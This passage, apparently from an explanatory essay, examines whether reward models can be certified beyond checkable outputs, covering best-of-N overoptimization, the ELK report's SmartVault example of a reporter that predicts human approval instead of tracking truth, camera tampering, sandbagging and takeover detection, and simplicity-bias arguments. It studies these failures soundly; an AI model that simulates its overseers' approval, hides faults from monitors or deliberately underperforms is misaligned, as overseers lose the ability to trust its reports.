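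Suppose the agent can go to room A or room B, and the door to room C is locked. Comparisons determine how much better A is than B. Two learned reward functions might give C values of −100 and +100 and both fit the data perfectly. Both lead to the same behavior while the door stays locked, but if someone unlocks it in deployment, an agent using the first function avoids C and an agent using the second goes there. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states differ greatly between training and deployment, and that the learned reward there "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm."

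Demonstrations reveal even less about the reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so an expert would make the same choices under either reward function. If the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second in deployment, the averages become 0.2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that even modest changes in how the environment responds can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained. Ordinary reward-model training avoids this problem because annotators compare the outcomes themselves.

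These results place no restrictions on the reward function and assume that annotators follow the formula exactly. They also show that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decisions, and that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Small average error and large losses after optimization

Even when people can check every output, a reward model with a small average error can lead training to a bad policy. The relevant measure is regret, which is how much less true reward the resulting policy earns than a good policy would.

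A reward model can have low average error and still lead to high regret. Suppose a language model writes summaries on one topic. Of every thousand drafts, 999 have a true quality of 0.9, and the reward model scores them 0.9. The remaining draft is a persuasive fabrication with a true quality of 0, which the reward model scores 1. The mean squared error is 0.001, and a test on 100 random drafts has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The developers then generate many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N.

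| Drafts generated | Chance that a fabrication wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Training a language model to maximize this score without restraint would end with a fabrication every time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original language model's outputs. In the worst case, best-of-N has regret that grows like e√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Other ways of choosing outputs can't escape entirely, because for every method there is some problem on which its regret is at least

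¼ × e√C

C measures how much more often a good policy gives its preferred responses than the original model does. If the good policy always gives a response that the original model gives once in a thousand tries, C is 1,000. With that C and a mean squared error of 0.001, the lower bound is 0.25 on a reward scale that runs from 0 to at least 1.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, found a similar gap in the Bradley–Terry setting. They constructed a problem with four options in which the learned reward converges to the true one on the comparisons people make. Yet if a policy picks the option with the highest learned reward, its expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at least 0.1 at every sample size n above one. For a pessimistic policy, which marks down options that appear rarely in the data,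 the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a pessimistic method for choosing among drafts. It achieves their lower bound up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of drafts grows. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method stayed steady. But deciding how cautious the method should be requires an estimate of e, and developers can only measure e where they know the true rewards.

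The gap also appears with real reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed set of outputs, while in training the reward model scores whatever the current language model produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that when language models were trained against different reward models, the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the true reward improved.

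Two further theorems describe how close to the intended reward a learned one would have to be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 result about proxies that nobody can game, meaning that no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If developers can choose from a sufficiently rich, continuous range of policies, any such proxy must either rank them all exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. There are exceptions when the list of policies is finite. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance would guarantee low worst-case regret. But developers would need the intended reward function as well as the learned one to calculate that distance.

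### What carries over to a reward model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies whether or not a reward model recognizes tests. The proof requires only two candidates that agree on the tested inputs and differ elsewhere, as the truth-tracking and approval-predicting models do. The companion result on hiding the signal offers little help, since anyone can tell a summary of two thousand papers from a summary of five by its length. The mutual information then reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, and the formula gives V an upper bound of 1.18, which adds no constraint because V can never exceed 1.

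Srivastava's adaptive result relies on someone with privileged information to make rare failures common, but optimization can do this without such information. Training shifts a language model toward outputs that score well, so outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly may become common even if they were rare at first. Developers can run the same optimization before deployment, collect the outputs it favors and have experts grade them. This is an excellent test for five-paper summaries, but it doesn't help with summaries that nobody can grade.

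Srivastava's passive formula shows that evaluators being unable to judge an output is a different problem from inputs being rare. Suppose the designers test the reward model only on summaries that each cover two thousand papers, and treat that length as the trigger. Every test input then contains the trigger (ε = 1), and the lower bound falls to zero after one test, because the theorem assumes that a triggered input reveals the fault. That assumption fails when evaluators cannot judge the summaries, so the figure of 3,000 queries is not an estimate of the testing needed to overcome that limit.

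The framework of Skalse and colleagues fits the horizon argument better. They call feedback sufficient for a use if any two reward functions that produce the same feedback also give the same result in that use. Here, the feedback is the correct scores for all checkable outputs, and the use is scoring the uncheckable ones. If every reward function is possible, two of them can agree on all the checkable outputs and differ on the rest, so even unlimited, error-free feedback of this kind is insufficient.

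This conclusion depends on assuming that the true reward could be any function. Zhu and colleagues assume instead that it is a weighted sum of known features, which could come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. If the intended standard for summaries had that form, and the features varied independently across short summaries, enough comparisons of short summaries would determine every weight and therefore the correct score of every long summary. But a feature such as "weighs hundreds of conflicting trials correctly" might never vary among summaries of five papers, and then its weight would stay unknown.

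## How does the problem of eliciting latent knowledge sharpen the argument?

The theorems above count as a rival any reward function that matches the intended one on checkable outputs. A developer could fairly reply that ordinary training would never produce most of these rivals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes one that training might well produce, a model that answers as the people who labeled its training data would. The report was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. The problem in the title, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world when people can't check its answers.

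### The SmartVault

The main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the building's machinery, so an AI system does it for them. The core of the system is a **predictor**, which receives the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that this model predicts people will like.

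That other model is a reward model trained to predict approval. The search may therefore select a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The owners could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues think they should. But the security system's search might find a plan sophisticated enough to defeat those too, and people would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from such plans.

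The owners could also use the predictor to find out whether the diamond is still there. If the diamond is gone, the predictor must somehow represent the screen to predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond. So the owners add a **reporter**, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can follow everything, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard cases.

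### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by probabilities, so evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. The predictor's net might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

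The **direct translator** searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports its position in human terms. The **human simulator** uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

People knew what had happened in every training case, so both reporters give the right answer and have identical loss. When a plan hides the theft behind a screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

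The parts of the example correspond closely to those of a reward model, which developers usually build by adding a scoring layer to a pretrained language model.

| SmartVault | Summary scorer |
|---|---|
| The predictor's internal state | What the underlying language model has worked out about the papers |
| The predicted footage | The summary and the few papers that experts open |
| The reporter | The part that turns the internal state into a score |
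| "Is the diamond in the room?" | "Is this summary faithful to the papers?" |
| Easy cases that people fully understand | Five-paper summaries |
| Tampering that nobody can see | An omitted contradiction that experts would not find |
| The direct translator | A truth-tracking reward model |
| The human simulator | An approval-predicting reward model |

### Why human labels favor the simulator

Christiano and colleagues set aside contrived rivals, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic training techniques to rule them out. But the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since it copies the process that produced them.

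Any systematic human error in the training data favors a model that predicts approval over one that tracks the truth. Suppose the summary scorer trains on 10,000 pairs of summaries, and in 20 of them the experts prefer the worse summary for a predictable reason, such as its confident tone. Suppose also that both models always score one summary 1.5 higher than the other. The approval-predicting model has a loss of 0.20 on every pair. The truth-tracking model has the same loss on 9,980 pairs but 1.70 on the other 20, so its average loss is 0.003 higher. The difference is small, but more data with the same flaw would not shrink it. Random errors don't have this effect, because neither model can predict them.

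Removing systematic errors could be hard. If training the reporter takes a billion labels and none can be wrong, people must err less than once in a billion judgments. If it takes only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and having an AI critic point out how a judgment might be mistaken. Trainers could also look for the few labels that most strongly push the reporter toward simulation, and recheck or discard them.

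"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats label errors as the lesser problem, though. Perfect labels would only make the two reporters perform equally well in training, while a training method that already favored the direct translator could probably tolerate a few errors. Most of the report therefore assumes perfect labels and looks for a way to favor the direct translator.

### Better data and stronger evaluators

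The search is a game between a "builder," who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker," who describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says what the reporter ought to do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the situation makes no sense or that training would produce the right reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker's case counts only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information to answer correctly.

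The builder's first idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of, and the operator exploits one. The observers may check a few others, find nothing, and conclude all is well. A reporter that simulates the observers then gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

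The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels except when the trick also fools the predictor, in which case the direct translator fails too. But it still misses tampering that exploits physics no human understands. The deletion test for the summary scorer has the same limit, because a reward model could pass it by predicting the approval of an expert who looks for every kind of omission that experts know how to plant.

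Next, the builder gives people AI assistants that help them do science until they understand as much as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as intended. The breaker objects that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than people and their assistants would need. For instance, training a system to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The people would then still understand less than the predictor, and a reporter that simulated these better-informed people would pass every test. This counterexample depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a solution add only a little to the compute used in training, so a developer willing to use much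 more might escape it.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 prize contest for ELK proposals suggested a third approach, which is to train a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. *ELK prize results* points out that the model might instead extrapolate to an evaluator who is more careful than any in the data but still fallible. For example, a summary scorer trained on experts' verdicts after a day, a week and a month of checking might learn to predict their verdict after a year. That would extend its reliable range, but a year may not be enough time to check a summary of two thousand papers.

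### When the model's concepts don't match human ones

The builder's most ambitious proposal is to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them predict the footage best. If the search worked, people would have the predictor's knowledge in a form they could use. But the model that best predicts the footage might have no variable that means "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond had gone.

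**Ontology identification** is the task of matching a model's internal variables to human concepts. In the ELK report, the term covers the special case of ELK in which the model does probabilistic inference and the main difficulty is finding the match. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK report, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty. In a simple mismatch, a model reasons about atoms while its users talk about chairs. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of a model's reasoning have no short description in human terms.

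Suppose the summary scorer's internal state reflects a conflict between two drug trials, but only as a pattern across thousands of numbers that also encode doses, journals and writing style. A truth-tracking model has to combine those numbers correctly. Experts can confirm that it does so on summaries of five papers, but the pattern may be different for a conflict between distant papers in a collection of two thousand. An approval-predicting model only has to predict what the experts would notice, so it doesn't need to find that pattern.

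Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to "narrow" questions, whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. Examples are whether the diamond is in the room and whether a summary omits a trial that contradicts its conclusion. But the designers of the summary scorer also want summaries to give strong and weak studies the right weight, and well-informed experts can disagree about that. Even a full solution to narrow ELK would not settle this part of their standard.

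### Penalties on how the reporter works

If labels can't separate the two reporters, developers can try to separate them by how they compute their answers. They add a penalty to the loss so that training favors the reporter with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity may not favor the direct translator over the human simulator if the predictor's net is very large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But in a very large net, those definitions may be more complicated than the model of a person. Christiano and colleagues work through a case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. People in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects, while the predictor tracks every cell. The translator must store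 the exact cell pattern of each object, but the simulator needs only rough rules for how objects behave. As the objects grow, the patterns can take more space than the rules.

A penalty on computation looks better. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator may be able to look up the answer, whereas the simulator has to reason from the footage as a person would. The breaker replies that a lookup could take a lot of computation in a net with ten trillion variables, and that reasoning like a person may take little on the cases in the training set. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones. They left open whether a clever choice of training cases could make honest translation take less computation than simulation.

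The builder can refine the idea by penalizing a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation, when the finished footage is available. This favors the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs. The breaker responds by imagining a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may not have taken it yet. The fastest reporter stops at that point and answers "safe". A reward model could take the same shortcut if it can determine that experts would find no fault with a summary before it has worked out whether the summary has a fault.

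Developers can also penalize inconsistency across many answers. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a separate 1% chance of tampering with its own camera so that everything looks fine. Repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory raises the chance of tampering to 49%, which the predictor has learned but people haven't. When the vault's actions include those memory reads, the diamond looks safe about half the time.

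- The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stopped the robber, and treats the two as unrelated.
- The human simulator explains each reassuring picture as a person would. People think the two explanations equally likely, so it reports about 25% for each. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the picture.

Two unrelated events that each have a 25% chance occur together about 6% of the time. A trainer who compared many of the simulator's answers could notice that the two events hardly ever occur together in them, and penalize the pattern.

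The breaker responds with a reporter that starts from simulated human answers and then adjusts them to remove any pattern people might check for. Nobody has shown that this takes less computation than honest translation, and Christiano and colleagues call their own argument here "very far from watertight".

### Using the internal state as a random seed

ARC received 197 proposals in the prize contest and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One group of proposals begins with two situations that produce identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers. Trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, without knowing which answers are right.

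The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the result of a random choice. Suppose experts, after checking what they can of a long summary, would say there is an 80% chance that it is faithful. The reporter scrambles the internal state into a number between 0 and 1 and gives the summary a high score if the number is below 0.8. Two summaries that look equally good to the experts now get different verdicts 32% of the time because their internal states differ, but the difference is unrelated to which summary omits a contradiction.

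If a reward model's scores change when developers alter something that evaluators can't judge, the change alone is poor evidence that the model tracks the truth. Developers also need to know which way the score should move.

Several other proposals met every counterexample that ARC had published up to then, so they won prizes, but ARC found new counterexamples to them.

| Proposal | Why it might favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
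|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI system do a task | Honest answers carry useful information in a simple form | The reporter encodes other information in details that people can't check |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | A simulator's answer changes abruptly when tampering becomes too quick for the camera to catch | Small changes in the internal state can mean large changes in the world, as when "not" is added to a sentence |
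| Compress the internal state before the reporter reads it | Compression might discard what the reporter needs to predict people's beliefs | The most compact version may be a description of what people would believe |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update | A stronger predictor may add a new way of modeling the world, and simulation may be easier to learn for it than translation |

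### When the model doesn't know the answer

A direct translator can report only what the model has inferred. In the SmartVault example, we can reasonably assume that this includes the theft, because the model's main task is to predict footage. A model that did not represent the screen would wrongly predict that the camera would show an empty pedestal.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on several informal signs. One is a feature of the model's computation that reliably accompanies the fact in question and helps the model do its own task better. They leave doubtful cases to human judgment.

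A reward model's training includes no comparable test. It is trained to match experts' choices, which it can do on five-paper summaries without being able to compare the findings of two thousand papers. The underlying language model may have learned a lot of medicine in pretraining, but it may still not compare all the relevant trials when it scores a long summary. If it never detects the contradiction, it has no hidden knowledge to elicit. The reward model would then fail for lack of competence, and even a perfect translator would pass on its mistake.

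A high score for a bad summary can therefore mean that the model missed the fault, or that it detected the fault and scored the summary by what experts would think, and the score doesn't show which. A stronger model or more computation could fix the first problem but would not by itself fix the second. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task lacked the necessary information because they never received the story. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied looks closer to a case of unreported knowledge, because its claims became false much faster than its probability estimates worsened.

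Predicting approval is thus only one way a reward model can fall short of the intended standard. To score long summaries as intended, it has to determine whether each summary is faithful and base its score on the result.

### How much a worst-case counterexample proves

Each counterexample describes a way that a strategy could fail without showing that it will fail in an actual model, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it will. At first sight, they found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the most natural way to answer might be to translate what the predictor had already worked out.

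A coherent counterexample is enough to block certification, because it shows that the proposed strategy hasn't ruled out a model that predicts approval. It is much less useful for estimating how likely such a model is, because the breaker doesn't have to argue that the case is probable. Many of the counterexamples also assume that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating the model's knowledge. If that were false for real reward models, those counterexamples wouldn't apply to them.

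Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for aiming at the worst case anyway. A method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, perhaps with no clear warning and no time to develop another. Researchers can also examine many strategies on paper in the time one experiment takes, including strategies for systems more capable than any that exist. Christiano estimated the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

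"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes that, if people had to deal with a powerful system at short notice and without a complete solution, they should train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. The paper reasons that a reporter that fails on hard cases will probably say what people would say, so an alarm that people would not have raised deserves attention even if most reporters disagree.

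Critics have questioned whether this method teaches researchers much about real systems. One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* distinguished a robust theory from one that makes no assumptions. Physicists have made progress with assumptions that still hold when a system changes somewhat, and the commenter expected this approach to work better for AI than trying to handle every imaginable case. A visitor to ARC found the philosophical case for ELK sensible but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025).

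These are good objections to using the counterexamples as forecasts, but behavioral tests alone still can't certify a reward model. Even if a bridge assumption holds across small changes, someone still has to establish it for the reward model and outputs in question. Such an assumption could be well supported, though, and experiments might show that training rarely produces the human simulator.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

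The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on the problem less directly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new focus on understanding a neural network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. ARC aims to estimate the network's behavior from its weights, which might reveal failures too rare to appear in any sample. ARC still refers readers to the ELK report on its home page for its broader agenda.

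The part of ELK that matters most for reward models remains open. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher's personal account of the program, lists a tool for telling whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" as an optional ingredient that has mostly been set aside for now. Nobody had yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The account also calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem", but says ARC had recently spent very little time on it. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision and found none that reliably handled all three of its challenges.

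Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, argued in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that powerful models may learn to seek reward, or to pretend to be aligned, and that "there is no way to structure behavioral training to penalize these behaviors". He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

A reader asked how ARC's methods would recognize a chess program that was deliberately playing badly. The reply from ARC's side was that the program's estimated chance of winning would drop, and that a similar approach could catch an AI system trying to take over. People could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate would rise when an attempt began. But this would miss a takeover that left nothing for investigators to find. Covering that case would require a way to refer to the causes of people's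 observations as well as the observations themselves, and according to the reply, that work was still to be done. The summary scorer has the same gap, since an accurate estimate of what an expert audit would find is still an estimate of the experts' verdict.

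## Can a learner's inductive biases close the gap?

One objection to the argument against certification is that the same reasoning would rule out justified predictions in science and engineering. Any finite set of observations fits countless incompatible hypotheses, yet people predict eclipses and build bridges that stay up. They can do this because they favor some of the hypotheses that fit the evidence over others. A machine learning system does too, and this tendency is its **inductive bias**. If training is biased strongly enough toward reward models that track the truth, the designers of the summary scorer could have good reason to trust its scores for summaries of two thousand papers, even though tests on five-paper summaries can't provide that reason.

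### Grue, quus and no free lunch

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a record of successes can fit conflicting hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his example, which uses the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

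Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since a definition of "green" can mention one too. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have used more often in past predictions, which he called better entrenched.

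Entrenchment rules out the reward model that doubles the score of any summary covering more than a thousand papers, but not the model that predicts approval, because "experts would approve of it" is also an entrenched description. Publishers and film studios rely on predictions of approval every day.

Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle in 1982. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer should have been 5. Every earlier sum fits both functions.

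Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition. He considered their disposition to give certain answers, the possibility that they embody an adding machine, and the simplicity of addition, and argued that none of these is that fact. Simplicity might help someone choose between two hypotheses about what the person meant, but it doesn't make either one true.

Kripke's puzzle applies better to the designers than to the reward model, because anyone can run the model on a long summary and see its score without settling what the model "means". The designers have so far judged only short summaries, but they can say that an omitted contradiction counts against a summary of any length. The skeptic would reply that "any length" can be reinterpreted too, but Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

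In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved similar results about learning algorithms, now known as no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. An algorithm is given the right answers for six kinds and predicts the other two, which leaves four possible combinations of answers. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error over the four is 1/2.

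The general theorem for yes-or-no questions covers any algorithm and any training set that leaves out some possible inputs. If every possible labeling of the inputs is equally likely, the expected error on unseen inputs is exactly 1/2. A sensible algorithm therefore does no better on those inputs, on average, than one that always picks the hypothesis that fits the training data worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to weighting all labelings equally. Under that weighting, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, so the theorem assumes from the outset that learning is impossible. Their objection still allows the weaker conclusion that no algorithm can learn well from data alone in every possible world, so each one needs some inductive bias.

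Real data also differ from random labelings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that at most about 1 random string in 524,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, from images to tables of numbers, and most of these label sets shrank by far more than chance could explain. Since real problems have structure, a learner that looks for structure can succeed on many of them.

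### Why the summary scorer differs from emeralds

The objection is right about certification in the strict sense. Seeing a thousand green emeralds doesn't certify the color of the next one either, and people accept that. The bridge assumption should be judged by how well other evidence supports it, and that support is weaker for the reward model than for emeralds in several ways.

The rival hypothesis is a natural one because human approval did produce the reward model's training labels, whereas nobody thinks that grueness caused the entries in a gemologist's notebook. This is why the human simulator worried Christiano and colleagues more than contrived rivals did.

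Mistakes about emeralds would also be discovered, since the first person to look at an emerald after t would notice if it were blue. The good record of neural networks comes from cases like this, where somebody eventually compared a prediction with the answer. A wrong score for a summary of two thousand papers may never be checked this way. The record contains no successes on such tasks, because nobody could have verified them.

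Optimization makes the difference worse. Miners don't search for the emeralds on which "green" and "grue" disagree, but developers who train a language model against a reward model search for high-scoring outputs. A reward model that predicts approval gives high scores to unfaithful summaries that would convince experts. Such summaries can be rare among the drafts and still be selected, as the fabrications were in the earlier best-of-N example, so an inductive bias that gets the typical case right may not be enough.

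### How many bits is a bias worth?

Simplicity is the usual candidate for a bias that favors the truth. An exact measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard prior that gives a function of complexity K a probability proportional to 2^−K, so a function whose shortest program is one bit shorter is twice as probable.

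A perfect test record doesn't change the odds between the truth-tracking and approval-predicting hypotheses, so which is more likely depends on the prior odds. If the truth-tracking program is 20 bits shorter, the odds in its favor are 2^20, or 1,048,576 to one. Designers who could show that it is that much shorter would have little reason to worry that the model had learned to predict approval instead.

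But 20 bits is only two and a half characters of ordinary text, and changing the programming language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity can easily add or remove that much. Goodman's problem recurs here, because in a language with a built-in command for "grue", "green" takes longer to define.

It isn't clear which program is shorter. A truth-tracking program can apply one instruction at every length, such as "compare every pair of findings". An approval-predicting program also has to compare the findings in short summaries, since experts do, and it needs an added description of what experts overlook in long ones. That suggests truth-tracking is simpler. But the approval-predicting program does less computation, because it compares only the papers that experts would open. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but the difference matters for a reward model that passes each summary once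 through a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited amount of computation. The ELK report's Game of Life example also raises the possibility that the definitions needed to translate a model's knowledge take more space than a rough model of a person.

Errors in the training labels can outweigh any advantage from a learner's inductive biases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the labels once the model is known. A label that the model predicts with certainty adds no bits, and a label adds more bits the less probable it is under the model.

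Consider 10,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong because the evaluators share a blind spot. The truth-tracking model does not predict these errors, so the description has to mark them as exceptions. With an error rate of 1%, marking an exception takes log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits, and confirming that a label is not an exception takes log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits. The total is

100 × 6.64 + 9,900 × 0.0145 ≈ 808 bits

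A model of approval that captures the blind spot predicts all 10,000 labels and needs no list of exceptions. But if the 100 errors are random slips, neither model can predict them, and both need the list. The table gives the extra bits under each hypothesis, with the truth-tracking program still 20 bits shorter.

| Errors in 10,000 labels | Extra bits, truth-tracking | Extra bits, approval-predicting | Resulting odds |
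|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | A million to one for truth-tracking |
| 100 random | 808 | 828 | A million to one for truth-tracking |
| 100 systematic | 808 | 20 | About 10^237 to one for approval-predicting |

Two systematic errors in 10,000 labels would be enough to cancel the 20-bit advantage, since marking them takes about 27 bits.

The last row is unrealistic because no one could describe a panel's blind spots in 20 bits. Suppose instead that this description adds 500 bits to the approval-predicting program. Listing the exceptions to the truth-tracking hypothesis takes about 0.081 bits per label, so that hypothesis has the shorter total up to about 6,200 labels. With more labels, the approval-predicting hypothesis has the shorter total, by 308 bits at 10,000 labels. Collecting more labels of the same quality can therefore make a learner worse by the standard its designers intended.

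Marty and colleagues describe this effect in general terms. With very little data, the shortest description may use a crude shortcut, such as scoring summaries by length. With more data, a better rule saves more bits than its extra complexity adds. With still more data, the learner may adopt an even more complex rule that exploits peculiarities of the training data and fails elsewhere. The researchers tested this idea by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, a color that matched the right answer in some of the data, or small watermarks that predicted the answer well but took many bits to memorize. As the training set grew, the networks switched cues in the order that the compression theory predicted.

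Under the theory, the summary scorer's designers have a reason to train only on labels that experts have fully checked. This would remove the 808-bit penalty, but it would not show which program is simpler.

### Do real networks prefer simple functions?

The arithmetic assumes a learner that minimizes description length, and neural networks do something roughly similar. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives one explanation. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions correspond to far more settings than complex ones do. Training that finds a setting that fits the data is therefore likely to find a simple function.

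Goldblum and colleagues found the same preference in language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and this preference was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained language models with random weights preferred simple continuations. The team also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into the shape of images, fed them to networks designed for computer vision, and could still prove that the networks would generalize.

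Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a more exact connection. Developers commonly use weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero during training. Musat considers transformers, the usual architecture of language models, that apply the same layers in a loop and store weights at fixed precision. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function. As K grows, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute the function, in suitable units, approaches

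K / log₂ K

Making the weights as small as possible therefore amounts to looking for a short program. But the theorem is about the best possible network, which ordinary training may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that the usual probability distributions over weights do not reproduce the 2^−K prior.

The theorem is also too coarse to distinguish between two similar programs. For a function that takes a million bits to describe, the formula gives a total weight of about 50,000, and a 20-bit difference in description length changes that weight by about 1. Musat proves only that the ratio between the true minimum and the formula approaches 1, so the formula's error in the total weight could be much larger than the difference between the two programs.

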